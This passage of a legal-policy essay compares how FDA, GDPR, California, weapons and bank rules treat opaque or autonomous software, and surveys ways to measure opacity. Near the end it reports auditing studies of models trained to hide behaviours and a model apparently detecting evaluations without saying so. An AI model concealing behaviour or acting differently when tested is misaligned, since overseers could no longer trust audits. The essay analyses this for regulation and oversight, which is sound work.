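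The FDA's nonbinding guidance explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The latest version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that a developer state who should use the program and for which patients, and list the information it needs. The developer should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The program's output should include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and even if its workings are a trade secret.

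Three of the agency's examples show how it applies the requirement:

| Program | What the clinician can see | Regulated as a device? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies | The inputs, the full study reports, the basis of the ranking and the studies closest to the patient's case | No |
| Ranks authorised depression treatments using a database of clinical studies | The inputs, but not the full study reports or the closest studies | Yes |
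| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites | A summary of performance, but not all the inputs, the make-up of the data or the variables that mattered most | Yes |

The chemotherapy and depression programs do much the same job and could in principle run the same code, but they differ in what the developer gives the clinician. The depression program's developer could probably escape regulation by also giving clinicians the study reports, the closest matches and the drugs' warnings, without changing how the program ranks treatments.

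The mammogram program is harder to fix. Its developer could list the inputs and describe the training data by site, breast density and ethnicity. But the FDA also objects that the clinician cannot tell which variables influenced the recommendation. If the algorithm is a large neural network, its developer may not know either, so better documentation would not be enough.

The FDA does not expect clinicians to follow a tool's calculations. At a public meeting in March 2026, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA official Aneesh Deoras said that a tool built on a large language model may qualify for exemption from device regulation if it lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations. A model that nobody can explain might therefore escape regulation if it cites a guideline that supports its advice and that the clinician can check.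 A ten-line formula would be a device if its developer kept the inputs secret.

This makes sense if the aim is to catch a bad recommendation before anyone acts on it. The clinician has evidence besides the program's output, like the security officer who can see on video that a person is unarmed. But the model may not have based its advice on the guideline that supports it. The clinician can approve one recommendation without being able to predict what the model will recommend for the next patient.

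Time pressure can also make a program count as a device. If a decision is critical and urgent, the FDA assumes that the clinician will not have time to review the basis for the advice. It is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse when people are in a hurry. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it does intend to regulate the same program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The clinician then has less time to understand the formula, even though it may be no harder to understand.

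Developers cannot be sure where this line falls. Deoras said at the March meeting that some predictions about the next 24 hours could still qualify. The National Law Review notes that the FDA deleted most of its statements that software for urgent decisions automatically fails the criterion on recommendations, but left at least one in place, perhaps by oversight.

Of the guidance's 32 examples of regulated software, only the depression and mammogram programs are regulated solely because they fail the independent-review requirement. Most of the others are regulated because they analyse images or signals, or because they also give a specific instruction in an urgent situation. The neural network that marks possible tumours for a radiologist would be a device even if its developers could explain every mark, because it analyses a medical image.

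The FDA's reading of the exception has also changed. In 2022 it treated any program that gave a risk score for a specific disease as a device, however well the developer explained the score. In the commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write that the 2022 guidance seemed to set disclosure requirements that were "virtually impossible to meet". Developers did not know how to tell clinicians enough without revealing proprietary information. McCarty (2026) writes in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that the 2022 guidance set a "dismal record for pushback".

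In January 2026 the FDA issued a looser version without first asking for public comment. Developers can now summarise their general method in as much detail as suits the user, and the FDA encourages them to put the most useful information first. It also said it would not enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, including some risk scores, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the clearer advice on disclosure but question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since clinicians could act on risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

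Congress did not change the four criteria between the two versions. An agency applying an opacity test can therefore make it much stricter or looser without new legislation, so the test is flexible but harder for firms to rely on.

There is still no standard way to show that a clinician can understand a program. The guidance suggests that some developers may need to test this with users. When someone at the March meeting asked what evidence would be suitable, Deoras replied that the FDA has no specific recommendations, but may ask for such evidence if it doubts a developer's claim. The statute's wording also concerns the developer's intent, so a program could qualify because its developer supplied every study report, even if busy clinicians never opened one.

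A developer whose program fails the test can still sell it by complying with the device rules, which may mean proving to the FDA that it is safe and effective. This is close to Tutt's proposal, because both require more evidence of safety for opaque programs instead of banning them.

### Decisions "solely" by machine in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

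Article 22 applies to a handwritten formula as well as a neural network, as long as the system uses personal data. Unlike the AI Act's duty of human oversight, the article does not depend on a list of high-risk uses. Its weak point is the word "solely", because a company might avoid the rule by paying someone to click "confirm" on each result.

Regulators and courts have tried to close this loophole. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam heard a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software detected possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

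The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score, and it described its method only in outline because it considered the weights a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

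The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's step counted as a decision, the borrower could not get an explanation from the agency, and the lender could not provide one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

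Before the SCHUFA ruling, a lender could argue that Article 22 did not apply to a clerk with a credit scorecard because the clerk could overrule the score. Now it also matters how much weight the clerk gives the score in practice. The court did not say how much weight brings a decision under the article. If a lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, it probably draws strongly on the score, but it is harder to say if it refuses 60. Even a high rate of agreement is not conclusive, since a careful clerk might examine each application independently and still agree with an accurate score.

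The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". A decision with a purely nominal reviewer therefore still counts as solely automated, though courts will have to decide what "meaningful" requires.

Article 22 applies whether or not a system is opaque, but opacity matters once a company makes such decisions, because Article 15 then requires the company to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this duty in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy.

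The court decided that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough. If an agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

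A lender using one of the scorecards described earlier could easily comply by telling an applicant that having two late payments instead of none lowered their score by 37 points. The developer of a neural network could also comply, without knowing how the network works inside, by changing one fact about the applicant, running the model again and reporting the new result. The duty therefore gives people information they can use to challenge a decision, but it does not ensure that anyone understands the model as a whole.

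### California's rules on automated decisions

California adopted a similar autonomy test for businesses that use personal information. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote rules on technology that makes significant decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, housing or loans. Businesses that use this technology must notify people, let them opt out in some situations and tell them on request how they used it.

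An earlier CPPA draft was much broader. It covered technology that would "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". Substantial facilitation included producing a score that a human reviewer used as a key factor. The draft also defined AI separately, with familiar wording about levels of autonomy and adaptiveness.

Business groups opposed the draft. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued among other things that it conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. In May 2025 the agency narrowed the definition to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. As Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, explains, a technology "substantially" replaces it if the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

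- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

This test of autonomy is also partly a test of opacity, because the law treats the technology as though it had acted alone if the reviewer does not know how to interpret the output. But the standard may be quite low. A recruiter could perhaps meet it by knowing that scores below 500 mean a poor match, without knowing why a particular applicant scored 412.

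Suppose an employer buys a program that scores job applicants. The table compares how the two Californian definitions and Article 22 would probably treat different ways of using it:

| How the employer uses the score | California's earlier draft | California's final rule | GDPR after SCHUFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program rejects low scorers automatically | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter follows the score without looking at anything else | Covered | Covered | Covered |
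| A recruiter studies each application but gives the score the most weight | Covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| A recruiter treats the score as a minor factor | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The narrowing mainly affects the recruiter who studies each application but still relies heavily on the score. An employer can now stay outside the rule by training its recruiters and giving them time and authority. The National Law Review notes that businesses with sufficient human involvement avoid the "burdensome compliance activities". Decisions may improve if the review is genuine, but usually only the business will know whether it is.

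The CPPA also removed the definition of AI. One member of the public warned that companies might then claim that their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The agency disagreed, since the rule covers any technology that uses personal information and computation to replace human decisions, including AI. This answer is convincing because the rule depends on who makes the decision, so it no longer needs to define AI.

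This approach also avoids the dispute over spreadsheets that held up New York City's task force. According to the National Law Review, even a calculator or spreadsheet can fall under California's rule if it replaces human decision-making. The agency's earlier draft gave the example of a spreadsheet analysis that decides who gets a promotion. The final text omits this example, but the definition still seems to cover it.

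The agency's board unanimously approved the rules on 24 July 2025 (Lowenstein, *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope*), and the state's Office of Administrative Law later gave final approval (Manatt, *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*). Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions (National Law Review), so no enforcement case has yet tested whether a reviewer who approves hundreds of scores a day really analyses them.

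### Weapons that choose their own targets

Military rules rely on autonomy more openly than civilian ones. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A system still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. The definition does not depend on the weapon's intelligence or how it was built.

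A rule based on autonomy alone would cover too much, because a landmine acts without an operator once laid. The directive therefore excludes mines by name, along with unguided munitions and cyber tools. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. The officials check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

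The Pentagon exempts some supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks from senior review. The FDA, by contrast, regulates software used for urgent decisions because clinicians have no time to check it. In both cases, people can be too slow to intervene. The Pentagon is more willing to accept this because an incoming missile may kill the crew before anyone approves a response, and because these weapons have a narrow task.

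In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The ban would cover only weapons that are both autonomous and opaque, so an opaque targeting program that only advised an officer would fall outside it.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. By the end of 2025 they had a provisional definition close to the American one. The *Rolling text* (2025) from the treaty's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon qualifies even if a person sets the target's parameters in advance.

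The same text would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. This requires less understanding than the ICRC's proposal does. A navy that could not explain how a weapon recognises warships could still release it for one hour in an area of sea without civilian vessels. The effects would be fairly predictable because the navy had limited what the weapon could reach. The text encourages such limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks. It also advises states to use testing and training to make sure that the people responsible understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations.

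Governments disagreed about how much more to require. At a meeting in January 2026, some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomes a draft from July that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC considered this draft a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty, but still wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a bus carrying soldiers may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

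The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The group's chair said its safety measures rest on a requirement that the use and expected effects of these weapons "can be understood", according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made major changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. In another session recorded by the United Nations, Türkiye said the references to human control created no legal standard beyond existing law.

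The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with the report. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The conference ended on 21 November with only a pledge to hold further talks, which are meant to produce new rules within two years, and left open whether any such rules would be binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Even states that could agree on which weapons act alone disagreed about what to forbid, so the definition was not the main obstacle.

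### Models in American banks

US bank supervisors have long asked banks to examine complex models more closely than simple ones. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, covered all kinds of quantitative models, including those for credit scores and market losses. Under the guidance, a model was riskier if it was more complex, relied on more uncertain inputs and assumptions, was used more widely or could do more damage. Banks had to keep a list of their models and have people other than the builders check that they worked.

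Supervisors replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides model risk into inherent risk and materiality. Inherent risk increases with a model's complexity and with the number and importance of its assumptions. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and on how much business it affects. A model that helps a bank measure its financial risks may therefore need much more attention than a more complicated one that chooses which customers get a newsletter.

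This structure combines stakes with complexity, which is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for opacity, since a model with more parts and assumptions is usually harder to explain. The new guidance also uses complexity to set its scope. It defines a model as a "complex quantitative method" and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex".

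The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that checking the theory behind a model is sometimes impractical. A bank can instead use measures of interpretability, which indicate how the model arrives at its results, or compare the model with others. If a supplier keeps its code secret, the bank should still learn about the model's design, data and performance. It should also compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes, which can reveal errors even if nobody can explain them.

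In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI and AI agents, the systems most likely to be both opaque and autonomous, from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The detailed advice therefore applies to a bank's statistical model of mortgage defaults, but not to an agent that answers customers and moves their money. For the excluded systems, the agencies tell banks to decide on suitable controls through their general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to decide for themselves how to manage these systems.

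The agencies also said that the guidance creates no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

### Who judges, and who has to prove it

The five examples differ in who applies the test and what happens if that person is wrong:

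| Rule | Who judges first | Standard | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exception | The developer | A clinician can independently review the basis for the advice | The developer may have to supply evidence if the FDA doubts its claim |
| GDPR Article 22 | The company that makes the decision or supplies the score | The outcome does not draw strongly on automated processing | The company must be able to show that it complies |
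| California's rule | The business | A reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it and can change the decision | In practice, the regulator has to discover and challenge a sham review |
| US weapons directive | The Defense Department | The weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention | The weapon's backers must satisfy senior officials |
| UN draft on weapons | Each state | Users can anticipate and limit the weapon's effects | No outside body checks the state's conclusion |
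| US bank guidance | The bank | Checks are as rigorous as the model's complexity and materiality require | The bank, but departing from the guidance brings no penalty by itself |

The test in these rules is whether a clinician, reviewer, commander or bank has enough information for a particular task. None of them makes coverage depend on whether the system's developers can explain it. This makes the tests easier to apply, because an official can look at what a clinician receives without analysing a neural network. But the tests offer little guidance for a law aimed at models that even their developers do not understand.

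The autonomy tests have more history in the courts, and they increasingly depend on the quality of human review. Judges in Amsterdam looked at what Uber's staff actually did, the Court of Justice looked at how much weight lenders gave a credit score, and California's regulator listed what a reviewer must know and do. A law based only on whether a human had approved each step would repeat the problem these authorities have spent years trying to fix, which is that people can approve a decision without properly reviewing it.

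In nearly every case, the organisation that would have to comply also decides, at least at first, whether the rule applies. Firms do this under most laws, but it is a bigger problem with opacity because outsiders have so little evidence to challenge the decision. When evidence is lacking, a program is regulated if its developer must show that clinicians can understand it, but not if the FDA must show that they can't.

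## Can opacity be measured well enough for a legal test?

A law aimed at models that their developers cannot explain needs a measure of how well anyone understands the model itself, so checking what a clinician or a reviewer receives is not enough.

A court could rely on a measure of opacity only if it met three standards. Different assessors must reach the same answer about the same system, or a firm's duties would depend on whom it hired. A firm must not be able to improve its result without helping anyone understand the system better. A company with only one product must also be able to afford the test. Blood-alcohol limits work because different officers using different devices get nearly the same reading from the same driver in a few minutes. No measure of opacity comes close to that yet, though some come closer than others.

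### Technique and size

The easiest option is to use a proxy for opacity. A law could treat every neural network as opaque, or every model with more than a certain number of parameters. An engineer can check either fact in the model's files in minutes, and a second engineer would get the same result.

However, the technique a system uses is a poor guide to how well people can understand it. A logistic regression is mathematically a neural network with a single unit, so a scorecard that a clerk can add up on paper might count as opaque. A random forest is not a neural network, yet nobody can follow the hundreds of decision trees whose results it averages. A lender could avoid the law by replacing its neural network with a random forest, without understanding its own decisions any better.

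Counting parameters works for both the scorecard, which has a few dozen, and the forest, which may have hundreds of thousands. The count is ambiguous for some recent models. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, because it sends each token to a few specialised parts called experts. A statute could easily specify which count to use, but it is harder to say what a large count means.

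*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from October 2026, suggests that a network's size may be a poor guide to its opacity. Cammarata described training improved versions of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons were broadly legible at every size. In the small versions one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in the large ones separate neurons covered specific cars.

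Larger language models do take more work to examine. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need active on each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone tracing a single token through the largest model would therefore have about twenty times as many active neurons to consider as in the smallest.

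A size limit therefore works better for exempting systems from regulation than for deciding which ones to regulate. A legislator could safely exempt a model whose parameters all fit on a printed page. Above that size, the parameter count is a poor guide to whether a person can predict the model's behavior, and a developer can reduce the count by distillation without making the model easier to understand.

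### Asking people to predict the output

A more direct test is to ask people to predict what the system will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees how the model handled one case and predicts how it would handle a different version of that case, for example whether a lender's model would still have refused an applicant who earned €5,000 more.

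*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments with people. In them, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Every participant's model worked the same way, but the researchers varied whether it displayed two or eight facts about the apartment, and whether participants could see its formula or only its answer.

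Participants who saw the formula with two facts were better at predicting the model's answers, but no better at following the model when doing so would have helped them. People who could see the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information. A system could therefore pass a simulation test even though its users became worse at catching its errors, and the need to catch errors is much of the reason for caring about opacity.

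Researchers now often use language models instead of people to make the predictions, because they are cheaper. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both, and compares their predictions before and after they see an explanation to measure what the explanation added.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied a test of this kind to language models' explanations of their own unusual behaviour and mistakes. Five other models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and predicted what would happen if the prompt changed. The explanations did not improve their predictions. The researchers then trained the explaining models to give better explanations. The new explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

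That result is a problem for a legal test because an honest assessor using Gemma 3 12B could report that the trained explanations made a system more predictable, while an equally honest one using Claude Opus 4.8 could report the opposite. A statute or regulator would have to name the predictor and replace it as models improved.

The scoring needs care too. Suppose a fraud model clears 95% of payments. Someone who knows nothing about it can be right 95% of the time by always guessing "cleared". A fair score measures how much of the remaining gap an assessor closes:

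skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

An assessor who gets 97% right has a skill of only (0.97 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.4. Without this correction, a firm could make almost any system look well understood by choosing easy cases.

Simulation tests suit systems with a few possible outputs. Nobody can predict a language model's reply word for word, so researchers ask yes-or-no questions about the reply. Whoever writes those questions has a lot of influence over the score.

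### Explanations fitted after the fact

Many firms use separate software to explain a model's decisions. The software typically makes small changes to inputs such as income or late payments, measures how the score changes, and attributes a share of the score to each input. These explanations can mislead because they describe an approximation of the model rather than how it works.

A law could try to get round this by treating a system as understood when several methods give the same explanation. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) applied six leading methods to eight models and four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. For example, one method might attribute a refused loan mainly to late payments, while another might attribute the same decision mainly to income. Of the practitioners they interviewed, 84% had run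 into such disagreements in their daily work, and none seemed to have a principled way to decide which method to believe.

Agreement between explanation methods would not prove much either, because developers can train a model to increase it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes consensus between the methods one of the goals of training. The technique is meant to help practitioners who need consistent explanations, but a firm could also use it to pass a legal test of agreement.

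A more basic doubt is whether a plausible explanation of a network shows anything about how it works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random and which have learned nothing. Neuroscientists demonstrated the same kind of failure in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to respond to human emotions. The standard statistics of the time had produced false positives. Any legal test built on explanations would need to apply the same method to a random network as a control. If the method explains that network as convincingly as the firm's product, its explanation of the product is very weak evidence of how the product works.

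### Interpretability coverage

Another approach is to look inside the model and measure how much of its behaviour the known parts account for. In *Circuit Tracing*, a detailed version published by Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate a language model's internal calculations using "features", units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For any prompt, they could then graph how the features influenced one another and the answer. They put whatever the second network failed to reproduce into error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

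A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of a successful trace. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, and the model answered Sacramento.

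Coverage is a calculation on such a graph. Take an invented one with only two features:

| Part of the graph | Influence on the answer | Share of its own input that is not error |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 1 | 80% (60% from feature A, 20% from feature B) |
| Feature A | 0.6 | 90% |
| Feature B | 0.2 | 50% |

The replacement score counts only the paths that run from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error node:

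0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.64

The completeness score gives partial credit. It averages the last column of the table, weighting each part by its influence:

(1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.80

So the researchers "understand" 64% or 80% of the same calculation, depending on the formula. The real figures are similar. For a representative prompt in a small 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues got a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With a simpler type of imitation network, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78, so the same model looked much more opaque by the replacement score.

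They also swapped the imitation into the small model and checked whether the model still predicted the same next word. It did on half of a varied set of prompts, from which they had removed the easiest.

A high score does not mean that a person can follow the graph. To make it readable, researchers delete the least influential nodes, which lowers the coverage. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues reported these combinations:

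| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A firm that wanted a good score would submit the graph with 236 nodes, which few inspectors could understand. The law would have to specify the formula, the imitation method and the size of the graph, and even then the choice of prompts would affect the score. Other coverage measures have the same weakness. To isolate a circuit, researchers switch off parts of a model. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which they vary this experiment, and finds that the scores for three published circuits are highly sensitive to such details.

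Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method fails more on some kinds of prompt than others. It takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so on a multiple-choice question it shows that the model picked the option marked as correct, but not how that option came to be marked. It also failed on a prompt that would matter more to a regulator than a question about the capital of Texas. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling, Claude refused, but nearly all the graph's nodes on the disguised words were errors.

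The time required is another obstacle. In its plain-language summary of the work, Anthropic said that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of a few dozen words. An AI agent may read and write many thousands of words in one task.

### What the 2026 results on neurons add

Researchers built imitation networks because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Several results from 2026 suggest that this view of neurons was too pessimistic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as compact as circuits made of learned features. If this holds, an assessor could analyze the neurons directly and avoid the errors that an imitation network introduces.

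Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains part of the change by examining what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" to the output for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, a pair that looks arbitrary if one examines only what activates the neuron. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

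The descriptions also have some predictive value. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only that description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents can do this work far faster than people, so the cost of coverage tests may fall quickly.

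Writing a figure like Cammarata's 90% into law would be a mistake, partly because the number depends on choices that the essay discusses, such as how much weak activity to count and what qualifies as one job. The same applies to Tigges and colleagues' finding that a model can work almost normally with only its strongest 7.8% of expert neurons. inneratom-ai calculates that the share is about 18% if the always-active shared part of the model is included.

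More importantly, someone can know what each neuron does without knowing what the model will do, just as a person can understand every word in a contract without foreseeing how a dispute over it will end. If the law treated a model as understood when 90% of its neurons were legible, it might exempt most large language models even though their developers could not predict how they would behave in an unfamiliar situation. It is also unclear how far the results extend. Cammarata reports similar findings in open models with trillions of parameters, but testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques work on those labs' unpublished designs.

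### Can outside assessors find and predict behaviour?

If looking inside a model brings real understanding, it should help investigators discover behaviour that nobody has told them about. *AuditBench* (2026) tests this by training hidden behaviours into language models, giving an AI agent various tools, and measuring how often the agent identifies the behaviours.

Tools that read the model's internal activity helped only sometimes. They raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents and then been through one kind of training to conceal it, but hardly changed the rate on models that had learned it from example conversations. Tools that simply questioned the model in a structured way did best. Average success ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the behaviour and its concealment. A developer's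 training choices, which an auditor might never see, could therefore greatly affect the outcome of an audit.

Tools for interpreting a model's internal activity are improving. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate that activity into ordinary sentences. Agents with these translations beat agents without them on an auditing benchmark, even when they could not see the misbehaving model's training data.

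Assessors also have to agree on the right answer. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether 13 AuditBench models showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. To pass, a model had to show it in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might have been right.

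*Pando* (2026) tests whether an assessor can predict a model's decisions on new inputs, which is closer to what a statute would need. The researchers train a model to follow a secret decision tree, which gives them an exact answer key. Every agent acting as an assessor sees the same ten questions and answers, and some also receive an interpretability tool's output for those ten cases, so any difference in their predictions comes from the tool. The setting is much simpler than a real audit, so a method that does poorly here is unlikely to work on a commercial product.

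A regulator could run a similar test by choosing cases the developer has not seen, having assessors write down their predictions, running the system, and scoring the predictions against a baseline. This fits the definition of opacity better than the other measures because it tests whether specified people with full access to the system can predict what it will do. It is also fairly hard to cheat if the cases stay secret.

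The assessors must not run the system, or a copy of it, on the test cases, because they could then predict every answer correctly without understanding the system.

The rarer the failures that matter under the law, the more cases assessors need to test. If they predict 300 random cases and get them all right, the regulator can be 95% confident that their error rate is below 1%, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases. At ten minutes a case, a person would need 5,000 hours, though software could finish in a few hours if the rules allow its use.

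The test also doesn't cover situations that the sample leaves out, and some models can detect when they are being tested. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model appeared to detect an evaluation without mentioning it in its output. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, correctly predicting its behaviour in the test doesn't show that anyone can predict it elsewhere. This is not a concern for a credit model that approves or refuses applications, and a prediction test for such a model could probably meet all three standards today, but a test for a general-purpose agent could not.

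### Disclosure scores

Some published scores measure openness, though they appear to measure opacity. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, for example about their training data. The average was 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's. Part of that drop may reflect tougher marking, since the researchers raised the standard for several indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 and disclosed nothing about their data or their models' risks.

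By the three standards, this is one of the better measures. An assessor can check most indicators by reading public documents, and a firm can raise its score only by publishing more. But it measures secrecy, which is only one cause of opacity. A developer could score very well by publishing the code, data and parameters of a model that no one can explain, while a lender that kept a ten-line formula secret would score badly.

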